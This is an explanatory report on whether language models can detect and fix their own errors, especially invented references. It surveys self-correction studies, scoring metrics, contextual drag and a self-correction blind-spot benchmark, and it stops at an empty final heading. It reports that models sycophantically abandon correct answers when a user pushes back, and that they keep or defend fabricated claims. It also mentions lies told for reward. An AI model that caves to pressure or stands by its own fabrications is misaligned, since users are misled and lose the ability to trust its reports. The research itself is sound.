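# Fresh-context self-verification compared with in-context self-correction

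## What is a self-check, and how is one scored?

A self-check is any procedure in which a language model helps judge its own output without outside evidence. Researchers study self-checks because language models make things up. A model asked for a source can return a plausible title, author list and year for a publication that doesn't exist. Such references now appear in published papers. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers which found that the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Two large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, now use automated reference checks and pass flagged entries to human reviewers, according to *CiteAnchor* (2026).

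Tools of that kind look references up in databases, whereas a self-check relies only on the model. Lookup is more accurate for references, as Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*. They chose invented references because, like fruit flies in biology, they are easy to study, since anyone can check whether a title exists. They hoped the same methods would also work for claims that no index lists.

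One of the invented titles they collected was "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". It seems to combine two real titles, one about grid computing and one about the cloud. A reader who sees it in a chatbot's answer and has no search engine could test it in four ways.

The reader can reply to the answer by asking whether the model is sure the paper exists. This is in-context self-correction, in which the model reviews, and perhaps revises, its answer in the conversation that produced it. For a fresh-context check, the reader instead opens a new conversation containing only a question about the title.

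A less direct way is to ask who wrote the paper several times, in separate sessions, and compare the names. This is sampling consistency, which means judging a claim by how far independently sampled answers agree. Agrawal and colleagues took the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses one at a time and ask open questions. In their worked example, one session gave four authors for a survey of communication complexity and another gave three different people. The model rated the overlap 0 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that saw a paper in training tends to name the same authors each time, but one that is guessing may name different people because it has many plausible names to choose from.

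Finally, the reader can ask the model how likely the paper is to exist, as a percentage. The model's answer is a verbalized confidence, a level of certainty stated in words or numbers.

These methods can overlap. You can ask the model for its confidence in the old conversation or a new one, and you can ask it a yes-or-no question ten times and use the share of yeses as the score. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses another technique, P(True), for comparison. P(True) shows the model an answer beside some alternatives, and the score is the model's internal probability that the next word is "True", rather than a verbalized confidence.

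### What the model has in front of it

The old conversation and a new one differ in what the context window contains. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this window as all the text a model can reference while it generates a response, including the response itself. The context window is like a working memory for one conversation, and is separate from the training data, the much larger body of text that shaped the model's parameters.

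A conversation consists of user turns, which the user writes, and assistant turns, which the model writes. Both stay in the context window, so each reply becomes part of the input for the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the programming interface is stateless by default. It keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's program sends the whole history again every time, with each message labelled by role. When the user asks "are you sure?", the model processes the original request, its own invented reference and the new question together. If the program instead starts a new history that holds only the title, the model sees nothing else from the earlier conversation. Its parameters are still the same, so whatever it learned or failed to learn in training is unchanged.

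Since the program supplies the history, it can also supply a false one. Anthropic notes that developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using the model's output. A researcher can therefore insert a mistake the model never made into an assistant turn, or move a sentence from the assistant's turn to the user's without changing its wording.

A new chat in a consumer app is not always a fresh context. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that, with Memory on, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories and custom instructions. The closest option to a fresh context is a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" before the first message, which excludes all three. Even then, OpenAI may use information from earlier conversations for limited safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

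Fresh-context checks also differ in the information they give the reviewing model. In *Verification Mirage*, which uses questions about medical images, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the model the image, the question and the proposed answer, but not the correct answer. Some of Agrawal and colleagues' prompts contain only a title, while others add that a language model produced it.

Why should the same model do better at a second look? The usual argument is that checking is easier than producing. "What is the capital of France?" requires the model to find a name among all possible names, while "Is Paris the capital of France?" requires one word out of two. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks the generation-verification gap. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the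 link between them into a formula. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and count a statement as valid if the model's probability of producing it lies above a threshold. Then, approximately,

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × misclassification rate on the mixture.

A model that cannot tell valid statements from errors must therefore produce errors. The inequality does not imply the converse, so a model that produces errors may or may not be able to recognise them, and a self-check is useful only if it can. Jin and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Checking the solution of an equation takes one substitution, but checking what an X-ray shows may mean reading the X-ray again with a plausible answer already in view.

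### Fabrications and other errors

Made-up statements are commonly called "hallucinations", but the term has several meanings. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the birthday is in autumn. Agrawal and colleagues instead define hallucination by its origin, as fabricated text with little or no grounding in the training data.

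These definitions differ on how to classify the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. The claim is false but common on the internet, so a model that repeats it has learned it from training data rather than invented it. Such a belief should be stable, and the model may well repeat it in every session, whereas the birthday answers changed from one attempt to the next. Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for this second kind of error, in which a claim is both wrong and arbitrary because the answer depends on something as irrelevant as the random seed. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib, KRAS G12C, and sometimes names KRAS G12D. They distinguish confabulation from consistent errors learned from bad data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

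A fabricated claim is a specific statement that the model made up. The term excludes learned misconceptions and slips such as miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, where recounting the letters in the prompt would give the answer. It includes made-up details within a statement about something real. *CiteAnchor* distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references that mix right and wrong details about real papers. In the second case, the fabrication is the wrong detail, such as a co-author or year.

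The definition by origin is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. Agrawal and colleagues instead searched the web for the exact title and counted a title with no results as fabricated, reasoning that publishers want their titles to be found. This works well for papers but would work badly for a remark somebody supposedly made at a meeting. Some titles are also hard to classify, such as a generated title that forms part of a longer real one.

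### Detecting an error and correcting it

"Self-correction" is a loose term too. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any method that refines a model's response with a language model at inference time, possibly with external tools. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) introduces the narrower term "intrinsic self-correction" for correction without external or human feedback, and only that case is a self-check. The survey divides the process into three stages: an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. One model does all three in same-model correction, while in cross-model correction another model gives the feedback or refines the response. The survey's definition excludes comparing repeated samples, because that doesn't refine a response.

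The stages matter because a method can fail at any of them. A model may miss the mistake, or notice it but have no better answer. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested repair separately from detection by telling the model where the mistake was. A study that reports only the accuracy of the final answers doesn't show how many wrong answers the model caught, how many right answers it changed to wrong ones, or how good its replacements were. Detection and repair are even more distinct when the mistake is an invented reference, because there may be no correct version to restore. The right repair is often to delete the reference, and a model that replaces one invented title with another has detected the problem without fixing it.

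### Scoring a check on 100 claims

Scoring a self-check requires a set of claims that someone has already determined to be true or false. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are fabricated, and a check flags ten of the 100 as false.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated claims | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| True claims | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

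The standard measures all come from these cells.

- Detection rate: the share of false claims that the check flags, 6 of 20, or 30%. Many papers call it recall.
- False acceptance rate: the share of false claims that the check passes, 14 of 20, or 70%. It always equals one minus the detection rate.
- False alarm rate: the share of true claims that the check flags, 4 of 80, or 5%.
- Precision: the share of flags that are right, 6 of 10, or 60%.
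- F1: the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or 40%.
- Balanced accuracy: the average of accuracy on true claims (95%) and accuracy on false claims (30%), or 62.5%. A guesser gets 50%.

The list leaves out plain accuracy because it can be misleading. This check gives the right verdict on 82 of the 100 claims, but a check that passed every claim would be right on 80.

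The meaning of "false positive" depends on which verdict the experimenter counts as positive. For Jin and colleagues the positive verdict is "correct", so their false positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted. Agrawal and colleagues likewise call it a false positive when a check passes an invented title. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, make "error" the positive class, so a false positive is a false alarm. The check in the table has a false positive rate of 70% and an F1 of 89% if true claims are the positive class, but 5% and 40% if fabrications are. To avoid this ambiguity, this report uses "false acceptance" from here on for the passing of a wrong claim, whatever term the cited paper uses.

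Many checks return a score instead of a verdict: the share of yes answers in ten tries, the overlap between author lists, or a stated confidence. Someone must then choose a threshold and flag the claims that score below it. A stricter threshold catches more fabrications but also raises more false alarms. Agrawal and colleagues argue that for many uses, missing a fabrication is worse than raising a false alarm, which favours a stricter threshold, though the choice is up to the user.

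AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one, with ties counting half. The 80 true and 20 fabricated claims form 1,600 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.75 means that the true claim scores higher in the equivalent of 1,200 pairs. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. For a check that gives only yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, which is 0.625 for the check in the table.

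Calibration is a separate measure of how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove correct. Of all the claims given 90%, for example, nine in ten should be true. A model that gave 80% to each of the 100 claims would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but its scores would be useless for picking out the fabrications, with an AUROC of 0.5. If it instead gave 99% to each true claim and 98% to each fabrication, it would rank them perfectly but badly mislead anyone who read 98% as the probability that a claim was true.

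### Own errors and planted errors

All these numbers depend on which false claims the test includes, so an experimenter who writes those claims decides how hard the test is. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model will reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more readily than "London".

Planted errors, which an experimenter inserts, allow control over what the mistake is and where it appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same mistake, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's turn or in the model's own. A model that corrects the mistake only in the user's turn evidently knows the arithmetic and fails to apply it. This comparison separates a failure to use knowledge from a lack of it. Own errors, which the reviewing model made itself, don't allow that separation. When a model accepts as real a paper that it invented earlier, it may be going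 along with its previous answer, or it may have no information that would distinguish the title from a real one.

In practice, a self-check has to catch the model's own errors, which are not a random sample of possible mistakes. They occur where the model has already gone wrong once. Few models would write unprompted that 1 + 1 is 3, so a high detection rate on planted errors of that sort is poor evidence of how well a model detects its own. For this reason, Kamoi, Das and colleagues reject artificial mistakes and use errors that GPT-4 and Llama 2 made. Labeling these errors took 14 expert annotators about 90 hours.

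Another model's natural mistakes lie in between. They are realistic, but they don't necessarily fall where the reviewer's own knowledge is weak. Jin and colleagues therefore give each reviewer wrong answers from six models, including the reviewer itself, without revealing which model wrote each. If a reviewer accepts its own wrong answers more often than the others', after adjusting for how lenient it is in general and how convincing each model's errors are, the difference is own-error dependence. Because the answers are unlabelled, this difference can't come from the reviewer being told which answers are its own.

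## What happens when a model reviews its answer in the same conversation?

In-context self-correction usually runs as a loop of answer, feedback and revision. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) builds this loop from one model and three prompts. The first prompt asks for an answer. The second includes the task and the answer and asks for feedback, with worked examples that steer the model toward naming a particular phrase and a concrete change. The third asks for a revision and includes all earlier drafts and feedback. The loop runs for at most four rounds and ends sooner if the model's feedback contains a stop signal.

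In one of their examples, the model writes a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. It then points out that this is slow, proposes the formula n(n + 1)/2, and uses it in the revised function. The loop did well on tasks like this, where a draft can be improved by degrees. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. In mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, its score only went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critique step was at fault, because the models rarely noticed their errors. On 94% of the maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The models could repair some errors when an outside source told them which answers were wrong, and the maths gains then exceeded five points.

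### Where the early gains came from

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by a team at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, then tested the loop on questions with definite answers. The team used GSM8K (grade-school word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, which the models had to answer from memory). Earlier studies had reported large gains on these benchmarks, but their programs checked the model's answer after each round against the known correct answer, called an oracle label, and stopped as soon as the model was right. The team ran the loop with and without the label.

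| Model and benchmark | First answer | With oracle label | Without label, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the label and fell without it. The label prevents the model from changing right answers, and it also lets guessing raise the score. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that picked an untried option at random after each wrong answer would correct half its errors in two rounds. Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8%, that would give 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with the label.

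Weak first prompts had inflated other results. One of the *Self-Refine* tasks was to write text containing 20 to 30 given words, but the requirement to include all of them was clear only in the feedback prompt. When the DeepMind team put the requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5's first answers covered 81.8% of the words, more than the original loop had ever achieved. Running the loop on those answers lowered the figure to 75.1%.

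The 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found the same two faults in several other papers. It concluded that no major study had shown prompted self-correction working on general tasks under fair conditions, meaning that the first answer gets the same information and effort as the revision. The survey allowed for exceptions where answers are unusually easy to check. In the Game of 24, for example, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. Another exception is a list of politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name separately. It can also check a list of references one by one, but that helps only if it can tell a real title from an invented one.

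Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the DeepMind prompts had biased the outcome. The main prompt included the instruction to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are problems. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a snake in tall grass is most likely in a field. When told to find problems, it says that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest", but it keeps "field" when asked neutrally whether the response is the most appropriate one.

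They also set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick the most probable next word. Higher temperatures make the choice more random, which hurt GPT-3.5's revisions but hardly affected GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the order of the reply. GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict before its reasons, so one unlucky word could determine the verdict, whereas GPT-4 reasoned first and based its verdict on those reasons.

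Under these conditions the losses disappeared, but the gains were small. GPT-4's average accuracy over six datasets rose from 89.1% to 89.7% with the neutral prompt and fell to 80.5% with the "find problems" prompt. GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA, from 75.92% to 76.00%, amounts to one question in 1,221. Temperature can't explain all of the earlier failure, because the DeepMind team ran Llama 2 at temperature zero and its accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. The reply shows that a bad prompt can do great harm, but it is much weaker evidence that a good prompt helps a lot.

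### When does revision pay?

A simple formula connects these results. Suppose that a share a of the first answers is right, and that revision repairs a share r of the wrong answers and damages a share h of the right ones. After revision, the share of right answers is a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r. Subtracting a leaves

gain = (1 − a)r − ah.

Revision therefore raises accuracy only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a). At 50% initial accuracy, the repair rate only has to exceed the damage rate. At 80%, right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so the repair rate must be more than four times the damage rate. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as high. With oracle labels, h is zero, so revision can't lower accuracy.

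Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, states this formula and counts repairs and damage in 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One benchmark was GSM8K and another was BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. These four cases follow from the counts:

| Model and benchmark | a | r | h | r/h needed | r/h measured | Gain in points |
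|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 0.2 | 1.8 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 3.9 | 11.5 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 8.4 | 6.4 | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 12.3 | 10.7 | −0.3 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because it started with so many more right answers.

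The largest gain in the table may be overstated because the first score, 17.4% on grade-school arithmetic, is suspiciously low. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang reports a first score of 21.7% on GSM8K, while Liu and colleagues measured 83.6%. The first answers in Zhang's GSM8K runs were probably well below what some of these models can do, which is the unfairness the survey criticized. Even so, revision lowered accuracy for 10 of the 28 models on GSM8K and 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

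The formula also applies to the check from the previous section, which flagged 30% of the fabricated claims and 5% of the true ones in a set that was 80% true. The check flagged fabricated claims at six times the rate of true ones, and the formula requires more than four times. If the model correctly replaced every fabrication it flagged and introduced an error into every true claim it flagged, a list of 100 claims would go from 80 true claims to 82. The result would be worse for real references, since an invented title often has no correct version.

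### Standing by an error and dropping a right answer

A model revising its answer can leave errors in place or change parts that were correct. Instructions change how much the model revises more easily than they improve its judgement about what to revise.

Zhang's test of OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K is an extreme case of review leaving wrong answers in place. The prompt told the model to act as a verifier and to keep its previous answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. The procedure kept all 1,301 readable answers, 768 of which were wrong. Extra rounds of review may not help. Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona, whose team studied six models on translation, text generation and mathematics, said in the Communications of the ACM article *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that models' bias toward their own output grew stronger with each round of revision. The revisions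 often improved the wording but not the substance.

Pushing a model to reconsider can make it abandon correct answers. Zhang held the first BoolQ answers of 11 models fixed and tested five review instructions, ranging from "keep unless the passage directly contradicts it" to strong encouragement to switch. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it least, and stronger encouragement to switch added more errors than corrections.

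In the FlipFlop experiment from *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), a model answers a question that has a fixed set of options, a simulated user challenges the answer, and the model confirms or changes it. The researchers ran 67,640 conversations with ten models from 2023, seven tasks and five challenges. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points.

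When asked only "Are you sure?", the models changed 36.4% of their wrong answers and 24.8% of their right ones. If a changed answer counts as flagging an error, these are the detection and false alarm rates, and the balanced accuracy is about 56%, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Even if every changed wrong answer had become right, the question would have raised accuracy only for models that started below about 59%.

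Under more pressure, the models changed more of their answers, both wrong and right. When the user said "My teacher told me this answer is wrong. Are you sure?", the models dropped 64.2% of their wrong answers and 52.2% of their right ones. Laban and colleagues call this sycophancy, the tendency to side with what the user seems to think at the expense of accuracy. Averaged over all five challenges, Claude 1.3 gave up 59.9% of its right answers and GPT-4 only 10.4%. These models are now three years old, but the method has a lasting difficulty, because "Are you sure?" is both a request to check and a hint that something is wrong, and a user can't tell from the reply alone which one the model responded to.

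### Contextual drag

Even if the model recognises that its answer is wrong, it must write a better one with the wrong answer still in its context window. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a wrong draft pulls the next attempt toward similar errors.

They tested 11 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The eight tasks were four mathematics competitions, graduate-level science questions, a broad knowledge test, a test of reasoning about code, and the Game of 24. Each model solved the problems once with nothing else in the context, and again with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt. The prompt told it to go through each draft step by step, give a verdict of correct or incorrect, and then write a full solution. In a further test, the prompt stated repeatedly that the draft's final answer was incorrect and must not be copied.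 Accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for American school students, was as follows:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | One wrong draft, labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 48.8% |
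| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, lost two thirds of its accuracy, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Both lost more on the 2025 problems, where GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.2% to 90.4%. Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points across the maths sets. Accuracy also fell on the knowledge test, where Qwen3-32B went from 70.6% to 40.5% after one wrong draft.

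Accuracy after a wrong draft is the repair rate in the formula. The first column shows how often the model would have succeeded if it had ignored the draft and started again. For GPT-OSS-20B, starting again succeeded three times as often as revising.

The choice of problems and drafts limits what can be concluded from these figures. For each task, the drafts came from the three open models that did best on it, and the problems were ones those models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. That left only ten problems from the 2024 AIME, each attempted 16 times. The AIME drafts came from two Nemotron models and Qwen3-32B, so GPT-OSS-20B was revising other models' errors rather than its own. The drafts also appeared in the user's message. The next section discusses whether a model treats text differently when it appears in the model's own turn.

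Cheng and colleagues ran one test with a model's own drafts. GPT-OSS-20B solved a problem, then repeatedly received its latest solution back as a draft and revised it. Average accuracy over 16 such chains fell from round to round, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate with more attempts. The decline is notable because many of the drafts were correct, and correct drafts generally help.

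To find out what the models took from a wrong draft, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers as leaves and the arithmetic operations as branching points. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. For instance, changing (5 + 3) × 4 − 2 into (5 − 3) × 4 − 2 takes one relabelling. The researchers measured the distance from each wrong draft to the solutions a model wrote after reading it and to those the same model wrote without it. The solutions written after reading the draft were consistently closer to it, even when the prompt no longer invited the model to reuse sound ideas. The models were building new solutions on a similar plan rather than copying the draft.

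This helps explain why the label doesn't remove the effect. "Incorrect" rules out one final answer but doesn't identify the bad step, and the model can still see the rest of the plan and start from it. GPT-OSS-120B did even worse on the AIME problems with the label than without it. The label did help on the knowledge test, where several models scored higher with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. That test is multiple-choice, so learning that one option is wrong makes the question easier.

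A model's own verdict on its draft had mixed effects. Cheng and colleagues selected the attempts in which the model itself had declared the draft incorrect. In these attempts, Nemotron-7B reached 76.0% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 67.5% with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B reached only 28.5%, compared with 51.9% with no draft. This selection favors the models because it keeps only attempts that began with a correct judgement, yet GPT-OSS-20B still failed to benefit from that judgement.

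### Newer models and models trained to revise

The 2023 finding that revision lowers every score no longer holds. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues ran the loop at temperature zero with five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). Pooled across the models, scores rose after revision on every benchmark.

By far the most consistent gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, which ask for a set of true and false values that makes a long logical formula true. Finding the values is hard, but checking them takes only substitution. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% and damaged none of its right answers. On a multiple-choice set of hard reasoning tasks, the same model repaired 12.8% of all items and damaged 13.3%, for a small net loss. Within that benchmark, revision helped more on the kinds of task that are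 easier to verify. The survey's explanation that revision works where checking is much easier than answering has therefore held up better than the headline result that prompted it. Checking a reference to an obscure paper is not much easier than producing one, because a title has no internal consistency to test.

Some of the new gains are weak evidence of good judgement. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, even though it abandoned 77% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. When a model has so few right answers to lose, its score can rise even if it replaces nearly all its answers.

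Stronger models, by contrast, have more correct answers that a review could make wrong, and their remaining errors may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models such as GPT-3.5 corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model, and proposed that strong models make "deeper" errors. If that is right, the gains from asking a model to review its answer should shrink as models improve. Gemini 3 Pro, which Stav and colleagues also tested, gained only about a point on the hard reasoning tasks.

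Training can change the rates. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, makes self-correction work but often uses more than 100,000 examples of feedback. Google DeepMind's SCoRe instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries revisions and is rewarded for good ones. To reduce sycophancy, Laban and colleagues trained the small model Mistral-7B on synthetic challenges, which cut its loss of accuracy by 60%.

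Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples to reuse a draft it judged correct and start afresh after one it judged incorrect. Its accuracy after a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 problems. Both results were still below the untrained model's accuracy with no draft. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts than it had before training.

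## Does a model judge text differently when it stands in its own turn?

When a model reviews its answer in the same conversation, the answer appears in an assistant turn. To test whether that placement affects the review, researchers keep the text the same and change only the turn it appears in.

In the external condition of Tsui's Self-Correction Bench, the user's message contains a question followed by a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the internal condition, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues an assistant turn that already begins with the wrong answer, as if the model had written it. In the 1 + 1 example, the model objected to the wrong answer in the user's message, but when the wrong answer was in its own turn, it ended the turn without objecting.

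The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", contains 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as C for the letter after A. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 word problems from GSM8K with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems with solutions in which a language model really went wrong. The score is the share of problems on which the tested model ends with the right answer, and Tsui combines the two conditions into one number:

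blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

A blind spot of zero means that placement makes no difference, and a blind spot of 100% means that the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. Claude Sonnet 4 had these results:

| Dataset | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
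| GSM8K-SC | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| PRM800K-SC | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

On GSM8K-SC, for example, 65.5 ÷ 97.4 is about 0.67, so the model failed to make about a third of the corrections it could evidently make. Its blind spot averaged 41.4% over the three datasets, while 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering averaged 64.5%. Four of those models also had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic puzzles and problems about tracking shuffled objects, so the effect isn't limited to arithmetic.

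The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when a model corrects few errors in either turn. On PRM800K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 18.1% with the error in the user's turn to 2.0% with the error in its own, a drop of 16.1 points and a blind spot of 89%. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 30 points on the same problems but has a blind spot of 34%.

The two conditions differ not only in apparent authorship but also in whether the model is answering somebody or continuing a sentence. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two differences and therefore attributes the effect to conversational role. Nobody asks the model to check its work in either condition, so the 64.5% is not an estimate of how often "are you sure?" fails.

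### Training data and the word "Wait"

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. These are mostly polished answers, so they seldom include an assistant turn with a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". The median example had none in five common training sets, compared with 30 and 170 in two large collections of text from reasoning models.

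Results from further training support this explanation. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 samples from one of the reasoning collections shrank its blind spot by 76%. Most of this came from real improvement in correcting errors in its own turn, where its accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. But its accuracy with the error in the user's turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also reduces the measured blind spot. Reasoning models, which have seen many such corrections, had little or no blind spot.

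The kind of correction in the training data seems to matter. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* describes training models to recognise and correct artificial errors inserted into chains of reasoning. Performance hardly improved even on simple tasks, and models that caught an error often repeated it. The samples that worked for Tsui, by contrast, came from reasoning models' own attempts at problems.

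There is also a remedy that needs no training. Tsui added the word "Wait" after the wrong text in the assistant turn and let the model continue, which reduced the blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3% on average. Their accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they reached when the error came from the user. "But" and "However" helped less, at about 61% each. The models evidently could correct these mistakes, and the added word made a correction a natural way to continue.

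However, every item in the benchmark contains a mistake, so the results don't show how "Wait" affects right answers. It might make models drop them, since pressure to reconsider made models drop right answers as well as wrong ones in the "Are you sure?" experiments in the previous section.

### The conversational-role direction

Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each mistake in both conditions, subtracted the external values from the internal ones, and averaged the differences over many problems. This average, called the conversational-role direction, captures how the model's activations differ when the text is in its own turn.

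If this difference suppresses correction, removing it should make the model correct more mistakes. Tsui tested this by placing the mistake in the model's turn and subtracting a multiple of the direction from the activations at one layer. Subtracting three times the direction raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8% and Qwen's from 19.0% to 31.4%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. The direction was derived from GSM8K-SC, but subtracting it also raised Llama's accuracy on the other two datasets, so its effect isn't specific to one kind of problem.

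This explains only part of the effect. Both models remained far less accurate than when the error was in the user's turn, where Llama reached 65.2% accuracy and Qwen 89.5%. "Wait" barely moved the activations along the direction, so it must work in some other way.

### The same test with a model's own errors

Tsui also showed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters their own errors in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. For factual errors, Qwen2.5-7B did so in 5.3% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 10.8%. Llama had reached the right answer in 65.2% of cases when GPT-4.1 had planted the mistakes in word problems.

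The comparison isn't exact, because many of the models' own errors were on harder problems. Leaving out two sets of olympiad-level questions raised the results on one maths benchmark, but only to between 10.5% and 12.5%. Most of the gap is more likely due to models tending to go wrong where they lack knowledge, which moving a sentence to another turn doesn't supply. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch.

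The score also understates detection, because a model that noticed its error but couldn't find the right answer counts as a failure. For an invented reference, noticing would be enough. Larger models may also do better. But the large blind spot on planted errors is no reason to expect a model to catch most of its own fabrications when they appear in someone else's turn.

### Asking for a check

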